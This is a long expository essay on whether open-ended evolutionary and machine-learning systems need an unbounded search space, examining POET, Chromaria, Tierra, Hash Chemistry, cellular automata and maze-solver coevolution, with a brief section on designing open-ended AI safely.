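# Does open-endedness require an unbounded search space?

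## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

Open-endedness is the property of a process that goes on producing new and interesting things without settling into a final state. The usual model is natural evolution, a single process that has produced cells, trees, giraffes and human brains over a few billion years and is still going. Attempts to build something comparable on a computer began in artificial life, a field that recreates lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry, and later spread to machine learning. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) noted in *Open-endedness* that most evolutionary algorithms (programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions) converge or get stuck after a couple of days, and that even those designed for diversity soon find nothing new in the space they search.

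Many researchers have concluded from such failures that a system can be open-ended only if its search space is unbounded. This conclusion tends to combine several claims that need quite different support, and a worked example makes them easier to separate.

### A program that invents obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a program that creates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. Each walker is a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world, with four joints controlled by a small neural network. A run starts with one level course and one untrained walker. The program then keeps making new courses by randomly altering old ones, and keeps training each walker on its own course. From time to time, it also checks whether a walker from one course would do better on another than the walker already there.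 If so, a copy of the better walker replaces the one on that course.

Each course and each trained walker is an *artifact*, one product of the system. The *encoding* is the format in which the program stores and varies artifacts. POET encodes a course as eight numbers and a random seed. The numbers set the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps in a staircase, and the roughness of the ground. The seed fixes where in those ranges each obstacle falls. The *search space* is the set of all courses that this encoding can describe. A search space is *unbounded* if it has no largest or most complex member. POET's was bounded because no stump could be higher than 5 units, no gap wider than 10, and no staircase longer than nine steps.

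The *domain* is the world in which the artifacts run. In POET, it consists of the physics, the walker's body and sensors, and a reward for moving forward, with a penalty of 100 points for a fall. The *evaluator* determines which artifacts stay. POET's evaluator includes a *minimal criterion*, a pass-or-fail condition used instead of a score to maximise. A new course survives only if the walker paired with it scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. Among the courses that pass, the program prioritises those least like the ones it already has. A walker has solved a course when it reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

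A *stepping stone* is an intermediate artifact that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. In one run, a walker on level ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch, and 3,000 further rounds of training barely changed that. But a copy of it had moved to a course with small stumps, which seems an unlikely way to learn to walk on level ground, and there it slowly learned to stand up and jump. The program then moved the upright walker back to the level course, where, with more training, it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker.

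### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

In its strong form, the claim is that open-endedness is impossible without an unbounded search space. The idea goes back at least to Soros and Stanley's 2014 list of necessary conditions for open-endedness in artificial life worlds. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Enhanced POET*, the sequel to the first POET paper, that "innovation will eventually grind to a halt" if the domain has limits, however good the algorithm is. They use "domain" in a wider sense than the one given above, since the remedy they propose is a new encoding.

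The weak form is only that a richer encoding postpones the *plateau*, the point after which few or no new artifacts of interest appear. This has experimental support. Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that each version of the program created and solved. The original version levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version was still adding courses at a nearly steady rate in runs of 60,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding, because the enhanced version also had a new measure of novelty and a new rule for moving walkers. Even if it did, it could not establish the strong form, because every run ends, and a large bounded space could outlast a small one just as well as an unbounded space.

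Neither form of the claim implies that an unbounded space is sufficient, though it is easy to confuse "necessary" with "sufficient". A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on has an unbounded space and never repeats itself, but its output is uninteresting. In a less artificial example from Stanley and colleagues, an algorithm that searches for new ways to walk can keep generating jittery, disordered gaits almost forever, long after it has run out of interesting ones. The enhanced POET could in theory describe any landscape at any resolution, yet Wang and colleagues themselves expected its progress to flatten eventually. So the people who argue for unbounded encodings do not treat them as sufficient.

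Whether the strong form is true depends partly on what "open-ended" means, and the field has not agreed on a definition. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) compares several. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry required only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population. A large enough finite space can meet that condition, so the strong form is false under their definition. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues required the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity, which makes the strong form true more or less by definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by what an observer finds both novel and learnable, and allows a system to be open-ended either without limit of time or only up to a stated horizon. With a one-month horizon, the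 strong form is false if some bounded space holds a month's worth of novelty.

### What counting proves

The strong form has a short proof under the reading without a time limit, at least where the space is finite. Suppose an encoding can express N different artifacts, and the system gets credit only for an artifact it has not made before. The system can then earn at most N credits, however good its algorithm is.

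Deterministic systems, in which the present state fixes the next one, face a tighter limit. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) derives it for elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A row of w cells has 2<sup>w</sup> possible states, so without outside input the automaton must return to an earlier state within 2<sup>w</sup> steps, and usually does so much sooner. It then repeats the same cycle of states forever.

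Chance can break the loop, and so can an outside influence that changes the rule as the system runs. Adams and colleagues show that a row of cells driven in this second way can run for more than 2<sup>w</sup> steps without falling into a cycle. Each row is still one of the same 2<sup>w</sup> possible rows, so only their order can stay new. Whether that counts as novelty depends on whether the artifact is a single row or a whole history of rows, which can grow without limit.

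A search space can also be bounded without being finite. For example, there are infinitely many exact widths between 0 and 10, though none is wider than 10. The distinction matters little on a computer, because a number stored in a fixed amount of memory can take only finitely many values.

The counting argument is sound, but it has very little to do with any program that people actually run. An encoding of 100 bits, fewer than thirteen letters of plain text usually take up, has 2<sup>100</sup> members, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that listed a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> years, almost three thousand times the age of the universe. Adams and colleagues grant that, for real systems in general, the time to the first forced repetition may be longer than the universe has existed, so nobody could observe it.

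Real searches are far slower than a billion artifacts a second, since the program has to test each one. A run of the enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores and tried to create new courses every 150 rounds, or 400 times in 60,000 rounds. At 512 candidates per attempt, the figure in the 2019 paper, that is about 205,000 courses, a negligible fraction of 10<sup>30</sup>.

The claim does have some force when the encoding is coarse. In the original POET, stump heights moved in steps of 0.2 up to 5 and gap widths in steps of 0.4 up to 10, so each end of a range could take 26 values. If the lower end never exceeds the upper, there are 351 possible ranges for each obstacle and 123,201 combinations of the two. Roughness and the random seed make the number of distinct courses far larger, but a new seed only redraws the obstacles from the same ranges. A system can therefore run out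 of new kinds of course while the supply of distinct courses is practically endless. An explanation of a plateau has to identify what made the remaining artifacts useless or out of reach.

### Four places where a limit can sit

The claim is about the limit on what the encoding can express. In POET, this limit came from the maximum values and the short list of obstacle types. The list had no overhangs or moving platforms, so the program could never produce one, however long it ran. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the first paper that the system could "max out" its difficulty, and suggested more flexible or even unbounded encodings as the next step.

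The search may never find an artifact that the encoding can express. In 2019, Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, five times, with the same training method. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop at the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. Yet a walker that could cross the course had a network of the same size and shape, so the solution was expressible but not *reachable* by direct training. A bigger search space does not remove this kind of limit, and may make it worse if useful artifacts become rarer among the expressible ones.

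Which differences matter depends on the domain. POET's walker has a fixed body, so there is a limit to how wide a gap it can jump. An encoding that allows gaps ten times wider than that adds many courses but no new skill. Stanley and colleagues make the same point with bicycles, where gears for climbing are an innovation only in a world with hills, and only for someone who wants to climb them. Wang and colleagues expected the enhanced POET to level off for the same reason. They thought that in so simple a world, eventually nothing new could be invented that the walker was physically able to cross.

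Open-endedness also depends on which differences the evaluator can detect. The original POET compared courses by the same hand-picked features it used to describe them, so it would have missed any other kind of difference. The enhanced version ranks the existing walkers by their performance on each course and compares the rankings. This works for any encoding, but the number of possible rankings limits how many kinds of course it can distinguish. Five walkers can be ranked in 120 ways, ignoring ties, so the measure separates at most 120 kinds of course, even if the encoding can draw infinitely many. This limit rises quickly as walkers accumulate. Human judges have limits too. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more advanced Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, they start to forget older articles, and an article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow because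 they no longer remember the definition of a derivative. The series then stops being open-ended for that reader, although the supply of articles has not changed.

We can't tell from a flattening curve which of these limits caused it. One limit can also hide another. If a walker never learns to jump, or if gap width is capped at a low value, we can't tell how wide a gap its body could clear. The only sure way to identify the limit responsible is to change one and hold the others fixed. If the plateau stays at the same level after the encoding is enlarged, that is evidence that the encoding was not what stopped the system.

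### What is at stake for designers

Safety gives people who build open-ended systems a reason to limit them. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether an open-ended search can be constrained so that its products are safe. They see reason for doubt, because the starting conditions are often so far removed from the eventual products that the effect of even a small change is hard to predict, but they allow that there may be higher-level regularities a designer could use. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that such a system keeps producing artifacts beyond its original design specifications, so its designers cannot easily list in advance how it might fail.

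A limit on the encoding is a simple safeguard that avoids part of this difficulty, because it requires no forecast. In the original POET, no series of random changes could produce a gap wider than 10 units, and anyone could check that before the run began. But the guarantee is narrow. POET's designers also fixed the size of the walker's network and the range of its motor commands, and they could not tell from either limit which gaits would emerge.

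How much a designer gives up by closing the encoding as a safeguard depends on which form of the claim is right. If open-endedness over the period that matters requires an unbounded space, a system with a closed encoding will eventually stop being inventive. If a richer encoding only extends how long the system stays inventive, a very large closed space might last longer than anyone needs, and the designer could have both the safeguard and open-endedness. The designer could also limit the domain or the evaluator, though those limits have their own drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues regard it as an open problem how to direct such a system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended.

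## Artificial life: where the requirement came from

The requirement of an unbounded search space grew out of long disappointment with simulated evolution in artificial life. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray introduced in the early 1990s, the organisms are short programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory and compete for processor time. No score guides their evolution. Even so, *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) reports that every run eventually stopped producing new variants except ones that made no difference to survival. Researchers wanted to know what Tierra and its successors lacked, and a large enough space of possible organisms was an obvious candidate.

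### "Practically unlimited"

Taylor (2012) gives an early and clear statement of the requirement in *Exploring the Concept of Open-Ended Evolution*. In his terms, which come from biology, the *genotype* is the description that an organism inherits, and the *phenotype* is the resulting organism, with its body and behaviour. The phenotype corresponds to the artifact, and the genotype to its description in the encoding. Taylor's first requirement is a "practically unlimited" space of possible phenotypes, since a system can't go on producing new organisms if its medium has no room for them.

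The word "practically" makes this weaker than the strong form of the claim, since a finite space would be enough if no run could exhaust it. Taylor also doubted the usual assumption that the genotype must be unlimited, meaning that parents can pass on any amount of genetic information. The biologist Conrad Waddington had stressed in 1969 that genes and environment shape the adult together. If one genotype can grow into different phenotypes in different environments, an unlimited variety of environments might make up for a limited genotype.

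His other two requirements concern what happens inside the space. First, mutation paths of practically unlimited length must lead from the first organisms to a wide range of later ones, so the later ones must be reachable as well as expressible. Second, what counts as a good design must keep changing, or evolution will settle on one and stop. In nature, much of this change comes from other species, for example through food webs. Tierra has no food webs, because a program can write a copy of itself into memory without using up any material that others would have to recycle.

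Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, expanded the list to five. Organisms must be robust enough to reproduce. The medium must allow a practically unlimited diversity of organisms and of interactions between them. Parents must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves, mutations must often lead to other viable organisms, and something must keep driving the population to change. He claims that these requirements are necessary and together sufficient. His remarks on the medium concern the world more than the genotype. He complains that artificial life research has concentrated on evolving better information processing, when some of the most remarkable events in natural evolution were new senses and new ways of acting on the environment.

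Evolution in Tierra came to a standstill even though, by Taylor's account, its programs could produce offspring more complex than themselves. He argues that many artificial worlds like Tierra lack rich interaction. Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's memory, which keeps them alive long enough to evolve but also isolates them. If he is right, the standstill had little to do with how much Tierra's encoding could express.

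### The four conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, went further and proposed conditions that an experimenter could switch off one at a time. The first is a minimal criterion hard enough to keep the population from degenerating into trivial forms. On Earth, the criterion is to grow and maintain a working reproductive apparatus. (Minimal criterion coevolution, which breeds mazes and maze solvers together, later used the same idea.) The second is that new individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees did for giraffes. The third is that the individuals' own behaviour must determine where and how they interact with the world, because no designer could foresee which opportunities will arise.

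The fourth condition, the one at issue here, is that the potential size and complexity of phenotypes should be "(in principle) unbounded". Soros and Stanley concede that growth must stop somewhere in practice, if only at the size of the universe, but they argue that the representation should not impose the limit.

The argument starts from Russell Standish's definition of open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. Each level of complexity has a finite number of possibilities. A process that never ends will use them up, so it has to move on to more complex ones, and the search space has to contain them. This is the counting argument applied one level at a time, and it has the same weakness, since a single level may hold more possibilities than any run could visit.

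Soros and Stanley then predict that a system is incapable of open-ended dynamics if it cannot increase the size of its genetic representation. This is stricter than the condition itself and doesn't follow from it, because the condition is about phenotypes. Taylor had already pointed out how phenotypes might keep diversifying while the genotype stays limited.

The list is based on a comparison in which nature must satisfy every condition and every artificial system so far must fail at least one. This filter is reasonable but weak. Simulations lack a great many features of life on Earth, and most of those are presumably irrelevant to open-endedness, so the list needed to be tested by experiment.

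### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria for the purpose, and deliberately made it unlike Earth. It is a flat field of coloured pixels with a white background and a coloured border. Each creature is a small coloured image steered by a neural network. Its genotype consists of two other networks, one that draws the body and one that sets the connections of the steering network. Mutation can keep enlarging both genetic networks.

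A creature starts at the centre of the world. It has a grid of 10 by 10 colour sensors at its front end and a simple compass. At each tick, the steering network reads the sensors and sets four outputs, which turn the creature left or right, control its speed, and signal whether to plant, or settle permanently on the spot. The creature has 200 ticks and a single attempt.

The attempt succeeds if the creature's colours roughly match those under its sensors. The program sorts the pixels of the body and the sensor field into eight colours, calculates each colour's share of the two areas, and adds up the differences between the shares. A total below 1 is a match, while two images with no colour in common would score 2. The program also rejects any attempt close to the starting point, so that creatures have to travel.

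This match is the minimal criterion. A creature that fails it disappears without offspring, while one that meets it joins a queue of up to 100 parents. The parents take turns to reproduce, so there is no direct competition and no creature ranks above another. A successful creature's body stays in the world for the rest of the run, and later creatures can sense it and plant themselves on it. A creature with a new colour pattern so becomes a new place to settle for others that match it.

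Evolution here needs a founder that can already plant itself, because otherwise nothing would reproduce. Soros and Stanley bred the founders' bodies by choosing among variants by hand, then ran a separate search for a network that could steer such a body to a matching place.

### Which condition the experiment tested

The experiment removed only one of the four conditions, the creation of new opportunities. In the control runs, creatures could not sense each other, so they could match only the border and the white background, which never changed. Soros and Stanley did five standard and five control runs in a world with a magenta and blue border, and five of each in a world with a cyan and blue border. Each run lasted 50,000 reproductions.

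In every standard run, creatures spread beyond their starting region and produced new colours and new places to settle, which happened in no control run. In the magenta world, rings of mostly black creatures repeatedly formed around the centre, although no such creature existed at the start. Soros and Stanley recorded each creature's position ten times along its path and calculated the variance of the positions within each run. In the cyan world, the variance averaged 1,272.9 in the standard runs and 379.8 in the controls; in the magenta world, it averaged 1,579.4 and 625.3. Both differences were statistically significant, though each comparison included only five standard runs and five controls.

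The fourth condition was the same in all twenty runs, so the experiment could not show whether it is necessary. The controls suggest that it is not sufficient, because their genetic networks could grow as freely as those in the standard runs and evolution still stagnated.

It is also doubtful that Chromaria meets the fourth condition as written. The condition is about phenotypes, and those had firm limits. The steering network could have at most 30,448 connections, and a body could extend no more than 49 pixels from its centre. Soros and Stanley say that the encodings have no complexity ceiling, but this is true of the genetic networks, not the phenotypes. They accept the cap on connections because it leaves "sufficient space" for complexity to increase. That is sensible, but it means accepting that a large bounded space is enough for a run of this length.

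The 2014 paper supports the fourth condition only by argument. A direct test would cap the size of the genetic networks, change nothing else, and check whether the standard runs level off sooner. Soros's doctoral thesis, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018), extended the programme with Chromaria experiments designed to validate the conditions.

### The universe is limited too

At the York workshop in 2015, the computer scientist Wolfgang Banzhaf objected to any demand for unbounded complexity. As Taylor and colleagues summarise his argument in their report, the universe is limited, so it cannot support an endless increase in levels of complexity, and the number of possible combinations at any one level is finite. If open-endedness required unbounded complexity, nothing could be open-ended, including life on Earth.

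Banzhaf's answer was to require unbounded novelty instead. The number of possible novelties grows exponentially with complexity. Each time a system adds a level, as when molecules form cells or cells form animals, it therefore gains so many new possibilities that its novelty is unbounded for practical purposes. By his own premise the levels must run out as well, so his answer works only if open-endedness doesn't have to last literally forever.

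Others at the workshop doubted that levels could keep accumulating even for practical purposes. Guillaume Beslon argued that higher levels have smaller populations, in which a beneficial mutation is less likely to spread. David Ackley went further, arguing that each transition produces larger and slower individuals until only one is left, which lives forever, so a finite system can't be open-ended.

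Ackley proposed looking beyond a single system of fixed size. He calls a design *indefinitely scalable* if adding memory, matter or population always raises whatever ceiling it has reached, without substantial re-engineering. As Taylor and colleagues note, no finite series of enlargements can prove that a design has this property, but each enlargement can test it. They also recommend describing novelty as "ongoing" rather than "perpetual", and growth as unbounded up to a certain time.

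This gives Soros and Stanley's fourth condition a more defensible meaning. POET's cap of 5 units on stump height would stay at 5 on a computer a thousand times larger, whereas a limit set by memory would rise. An encoding with a built-in cap fails Ackley's test even if no run has yet come near the cap. Whether this failure matters still depends on how long anyone intends to run the system.

### Three kinds of novelty

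Part of the disagreement comes from treating all novelty alike. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adapts a scheme by Banzhaf and others that sorts novelty by how much it changes an observer's description of the system. The observer has a *model*, which describes the organisms and how they interact, and a *meta-model*, which contains the concepts used to build such models. Novelty can fit the existing model, require a new model built from the same concepts, or require a new concept. Each kind of novelty has a corresponding kind of open-endedness, in which the system keeps producing adaptive novelty of that kind.

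| Kind | Effect on the description | Example among virtual creatures | Demand on the search space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Fits the model | Limbs of a new length | A fixed, finite space can be enough if it is very large |
| Expansive | Needs a new model, but no new concept | Legs where creatures had only slithered | States that open up possibilities outside the model |
| Transformational | Needs a new concept | Flight where creatures had only moved on land | States that open up possibilities outside the meta-model |

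Taylor accepts a finite space for exploratory open-endedness. He says he is interested in *effective* open-endedness, which means enough novelty for the universe we have, rather than *theoretical* open-endedness, which would hold in an endless mathematical world. The evaluation must also keep changing, for example because of rival species or organisms that alter their surroundings. Under a fixed evaluator, a population will climb to the nearest good design and stay there, however large the space.

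Taylor then goes through the standard mechanisms of evolutionary theory, from arms races to the evolution of mutation itself. He concludes that they all help a population move around in a given space of phenotypes without enlarging it. He therefore has to explain where the extra space for expansive and transformational novelty comes from. In biology, he argues, it was always there in the laws of physics and chemistry. Physics allowed flight before any animal had wings, so the first winged animal showed that a description of the space without flight had been incomplete.

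If that is right, the space of possible organisms had to be far richer than the part already in use, but it did not need to grow, so "unbounded" describes it poorly. Taylor thinks most computer worlds are not rich enough for this. He suggests giving them richer laws or letting them access the outside world, for example through trading programs that discover new sources of data on the internet.

Taylor describes two routes by which evolution can reach unused possibilities. In the first, a part with several properties is selected for one of them and later used for another. In the second, parts are combined so that their arrangement creates a new function. Connecting batteries in a row only increases the voltage, whereas a chain of amino acids can form a protein that responds to light. Both routes can work with a genotype of fixed size, and Taylor states that even transformational open-endedness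 is possible with such a genotype. A longer genotype helps only if the additional genes can specify new traits. His account of fixed-size genotypes contradicts Soros and Stanley's prediction about systems whose genetic representation can't grow, at least where open-endedness means the effective kind.

Under this scheme, the kind of novelty depends on the observer. Someone whose first description of the virtual creatures already included flight would not count it as transformational when a creature first flew. The scheme alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a given program has a rich enough space.

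### Hash Chemistry: a larger space through combination

Hiroki Sayama's *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018) makes a mathematical case for an infinite space and illustrates it with a toy world. Sayama supposes that one possible entity is effectively the best, meaning that virtually nothing can outlast it, and he treats evolution as a search through the set of possible entities. If the set is finite, an endless search for new types must eventually find the best entity, which then takes over and ends novelty. If the set is infinite, the search can continue forever without finding it, though Sayama admits that a search that carefully avoids the best entity is somewhat contrived.

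Sayama makes the set infinite by letting entities combine. A combination is a *multiset*, a collection in which the same item may occur more than once, as hydrogen does in a water molecule. A thousand types of particle can form infinitely many multisets, because there is always a larger one. Sayama calls this jump from a finite set to an infinite one a *cardinality leap*, after the mathematical term for the size of a set. He adds that a countably infinite set, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, leaps to an uncountable one. Finite combinations of countably many items are still countable, so this second leap requires combinations with infinitely many parts, which no computer could hold.

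The toy world, Hash Chemistry, needs an evaluator that can score a group of any size. Sayama used a hash function, a standard routine that turns any piece of data into a number. The same data always give the same number, but the number has no meaning. The world is a square containing particles of 1,000 types, ten of them at the start, and each step proceeds as follows:

1. Every particle moves a short random distance.
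2. Around each particle in turn, the program picks a random group from those within a distance of 0.05. It goes on to score the group with a probability of one divided by the group's size, so that particles in large groups don't get extra turns.
3. The hash function gives the group a fitness *f* between 0 and 1. The program deletes the group with probability 1 − *f*, and copies it with probability *f*, reduced according to how crowded the area is. At 100 neighbours, copying stops.
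4. Each particle switches to a random type with a probability of 1%.

Sayama ran this for 2,000 steps at a time and needed 65 attempts to get 50 runs in which the particles did not die out. The particles soon went through all 1,000 individual types, but the number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising almost in a straight line. The groups also grew. By the end, an average copying event involved a little over four particles, and the largest involved nearly 40.

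Sayama then tested whether this growth had a limit by fitting two curves to it, one that levels off and one that does not. For the largest groups, the curve that levels off fitted better, which he attributes to the limit on crowding. For the average group, the curve without a limit fitted slightly better. But the two curves for the average are almost identical over the run's 2,000 steps, so the run gives little basis for choosing between them. The curve that levels off has a ceiling of 5.9 particles, and by Sayama's fitted formulas the other would not pass 5.9 until about step 310,000.

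Sayama says that the limit on crowding keeps the set of possible groups finite, so the model only approximates a cardinality leap. Groups of up to 100 particles from 1,000 types still number about 10<sup>144</sup>. The novelty in Hash Chemistry therefore came from expanding the space from a thousand possibilities to a vast but finite number. This supports the weak form of the claim, that a richer space postpones the plateau, but is not evidence for or against the strong form.

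Another problem is that a count of new types is weak evidence of open-endedness, because a large space fills with new combinations whether or not anything is adapting. When Sayama replaced the hash function with random numbers as a control, all 100 runs ended in extinction. He then raised the random scores enough to keep the particles alive, and the count of new groups rose about three times as high as in the real experiment. Selection was clearly at work in Hash Chemistry, though, because the average group kept growing only there.

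### The same leap with different results

Later versions of the model provide a rough test of how much the larger search space explains. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) reports much stronger growth in complexity than in the original. This version removes physical space and has random pairs of groups compete. The groups grow without levelling off, but one kind tends to take over and diversity is low. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) review the whole family of models in *Hash Chemistry*.

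A version of the model on a grid of cells showed no meaningful adaptation or growth. Patterns could combine, but nothing marked where one entity ended and another began. The next version treated each connected cluster of filled cells as one entity, and growth returned. The encoding has to identify units that selection can act on and have room for them.

Horiguchi and Sayama also varied the rules of competition while keeping the grid at 100 by 100 cells with 1,000 cell types. In some contests, a pattern's score depended on its opponent. Runs produced the most distinct patterns when this happened about 40% of the time, but patterns stayed small when it happened every time. The space of possible patterns was the same throughout, so the difference came from the evaluator.

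They describe the growth in this version as unbounded, although no pattern on such a grid can exceed 10,000 cells. Size is also a doubtful measure of complexity here. The program chooses competitors by picking filled cells at random, which favours large patterns simply because they have more cells. On much larger grids, Horiguchi and Sayama found that this bias can reinforce itself until oversized patterns dominate. At the York workshop, Alastair Channon had similarly warned that strings of bits in a setting that rewards length would trivially go on evolving new adaptive traits forever.

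### Finite automata that outlast their own limit

Adams and colleagues instead keep the set of possible states small and finite, and ask whether the part of the system under study can still be open-ended. They base two definitions on the recurrence time. An isolated row of *w* cells in a cellular automaton must repeat within 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps.

A row shows *unbounded evolution* if it is part of a larger system and its sequence of states or update rules takes more than 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps to repeat. It shows *innovation* if no isolated row of the same width, under any of the 256 possible fixed rules, could produce its sequence of states. A row is open-ended if it meets both definitions. The innovation requirement excludes a row that takes a long time to repeat only because it is a slice of a longer row under one fixed rule.

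An isolated row fails by definition, so the rule has to change during the run. Each rule is a list of eight bits, one for each pattern that three neighbouring cells can form. Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing it. In the first, a separate row of eight cells, called the environment, supplies the eight bits directly. In the second, each bit flips with a probability of one half at each step. In the third, a bit flips if its pattern occurs in the row and is at least as frequent there as in the environment, so the new rule depends on the row's state, its previous rule and the environment.

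The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that Adams and colleagues counted as open-ended.

| Width of row | Environment alone sets the rule | Random changes | Row and environment, equal width | Row and environment, environment 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.47 | 7.42 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 11.54 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 9.65 |
| 5 | 10.43 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.0052 | 0.03 | 5.82 |
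| 7 | 0.7 | 0.00047 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

Control by the environment alone becomes less effective as rows get longer, and Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs at a width of eight. This is because an eight-cell environment soon repeats itself, while the time the row must run without repeating doubles with every added cell. Random changes lose their effectiveness even faster as rows lengthen. Eventually all the cells hold the same value, and every rule then updates them identically, so the row stays uniform.

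Where the rule depends on both the row and its environment, the percentages hold up better, and they rise with the size of the environment. Adams and colleagues call this the only scalable mechanism of the three. The evidence is thin, since the widest row had seven cells and only 128 possible states, and even with the largest environment the share fell from 28% to 5%. More than 99% of the runs with the other two mechanisms also passed the test of innovation, and neither definition requires a new sequence to be interesting.

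"Unbounded" is relative here. A row of seven cells, an environment of the same width and the eight bits of the current rule have 2<sup>22</sup> possible joint states, so the whole system must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. The row can run past its own limit of 128 steps without repeating, but not past this larger limit. A wider environment raises the larger limit, much as Taylor suggested in 2012 that varied surroundings could make up for a limited genotype. A designer can thus keep the encoding small and still get longer histories, provided that something outside the encoding is large enough to drive them.

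## Mazes and maze solvers that evolve together

Adams and colleagues kept a small row of cells changing by connecting it to a larger environment, but they had to supply that environment themselves. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, let the environment evolve too. Their method, MCC, evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of simulated agents that try to solve them. The agents have to cope with whatever mazes exist, and a maze lasts only if some agent can solve it.

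In most earlier coevolution, players competed at a task that never changed. Wang and colleagues consider this too narrow for open-endedness, because two programs that compete at Go will never learn to write poetry or invent mathematics, however long they play. They argue that the task has to change too, and present MCC as an important early method in which it does.

Brant and Stanley also wanted to avoid measuring novelty. An earlier method, novelty search, selects individuals only for behaving differently from those in an archive of past generations, so a researcher has to decide which features of behaviour to compare. In nature there is no such archive, and an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. Brant and Stanley asked whether a constraint that simple could produce designs that were both varied and functional. According to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025),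 a later paper on coevolution, their work on mazes showed that neither a handcrafted fitness function nor a behaviour descriptor is required.

### One round of the algorithm

A solver is a neural network that steers an agent through a maze. It can reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population. A maze can reproduce if at least one current solver solves it. There are no other requirements. Offspring are altered copies of their parents.

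In a hypothetical round, the maze population consists of an easy maze A and a harder maze B. Solver 1 can solve only A, while solver 2 can solve both. Mutation produces two new solvers and three new mazes, and the program tests the solvers first.

| Newcomer | Origin | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 3 | Altered copy of solver 1 | Gets stuck in both A and B | Discarded |
| Solver 4 | Altered copy of solver 2 | Solves B, gets stuck in A | Kept |
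| Maze C | B with one extra wall | Solver 4 gets through | Kept |
| Maze D | B with two extra walls | No solver gets through | Discarded |
| Maze E | A with a wall removed | All the solvers get through | Kept |

Solver 4 can no longer solve A, but it can still reproduce because it needs to solve only one maze. Its new way through B also happens to work in C, which makes C viable. Maze E is easier than its parent but is just as eligible to reproduce as C.

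With these rules, Brant and Stanley's single run produced a wide range of maze layouts and successful paths through them, and the mazes became more complex as they evolved.

In *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found that evolution stagnated completely when the minimal criterion was extremely strict or fully relaxed. At intermediate levels of strictness, it diverged in an orderly way. Unlike Chromaria, MCC needs no fixed threshold, because each population sets the difficulty for the other. But both criteria can stay easy. Nearly empty mazes and agents that can only walk straight ahead would satisfy them forever.

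### How large a maze can get

Mazes could not expand indefinitely in the first version of the experiment. Brant later changed the maze domain so that they could, and took the result as confirmation that MCC is capable of open-ended discovery.

Limiting a maze's size also limits the length of its shortest solution. Take a maze of 10 by 10 cells, with a wall either present or absent between each pair of neighbouring cells. This gives 180 possible walls and about 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> possible layouts, far more than any run could try. But the shortest route through the maze never visits a cell twice, so it can't be longer than 99 moves. A search could therefore find a maze with the longest possible route while almost all the layouts were still untried. Doubling the sides of the grid raises the maximum to 399 moves, and if rows can always be added, there is no maximum.

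Even then, the number of moves each agent is allowed, rather than the encoding, may limit the mazes. If each agent had only 200 moves to reach the exit, no maze that takes more moves to solve could meet the criterion, whatever its size. The number of moves allowed would have to grow with the maze.

The first version produced mazes of increasing complexity, so unlimited expansion was not necessary for a run of that length. It should matter only once mazes approach the size limit.

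Brant and Stanley evolve their maze solvers with NEAT, which starts with minimal neural networks and lets mutation add structure. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) explains why such growth helps. A search that begins with a large network of fixed shape has to tune all its connections at once. A search that begins with a small one reaches large networks only by adding to smaller ones that already work, so it can find solutions that the fixed search misses. This argument is about which networks a search can reach, and it would hold even if the growing network had a maximum size.

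The same paper concedes that behaviour can become more complex, at least to some extent, while the genotype stays the same size. Its example is a cellular automaton whose behaviour became more complex as it evolved, although the experimenters had chosen the right neighbourhood size beforehand. This agrees with Taylor's account of fixed-size genotypes, but it also shows their practical drawback, which is that somebody has to guess the right size at the start.

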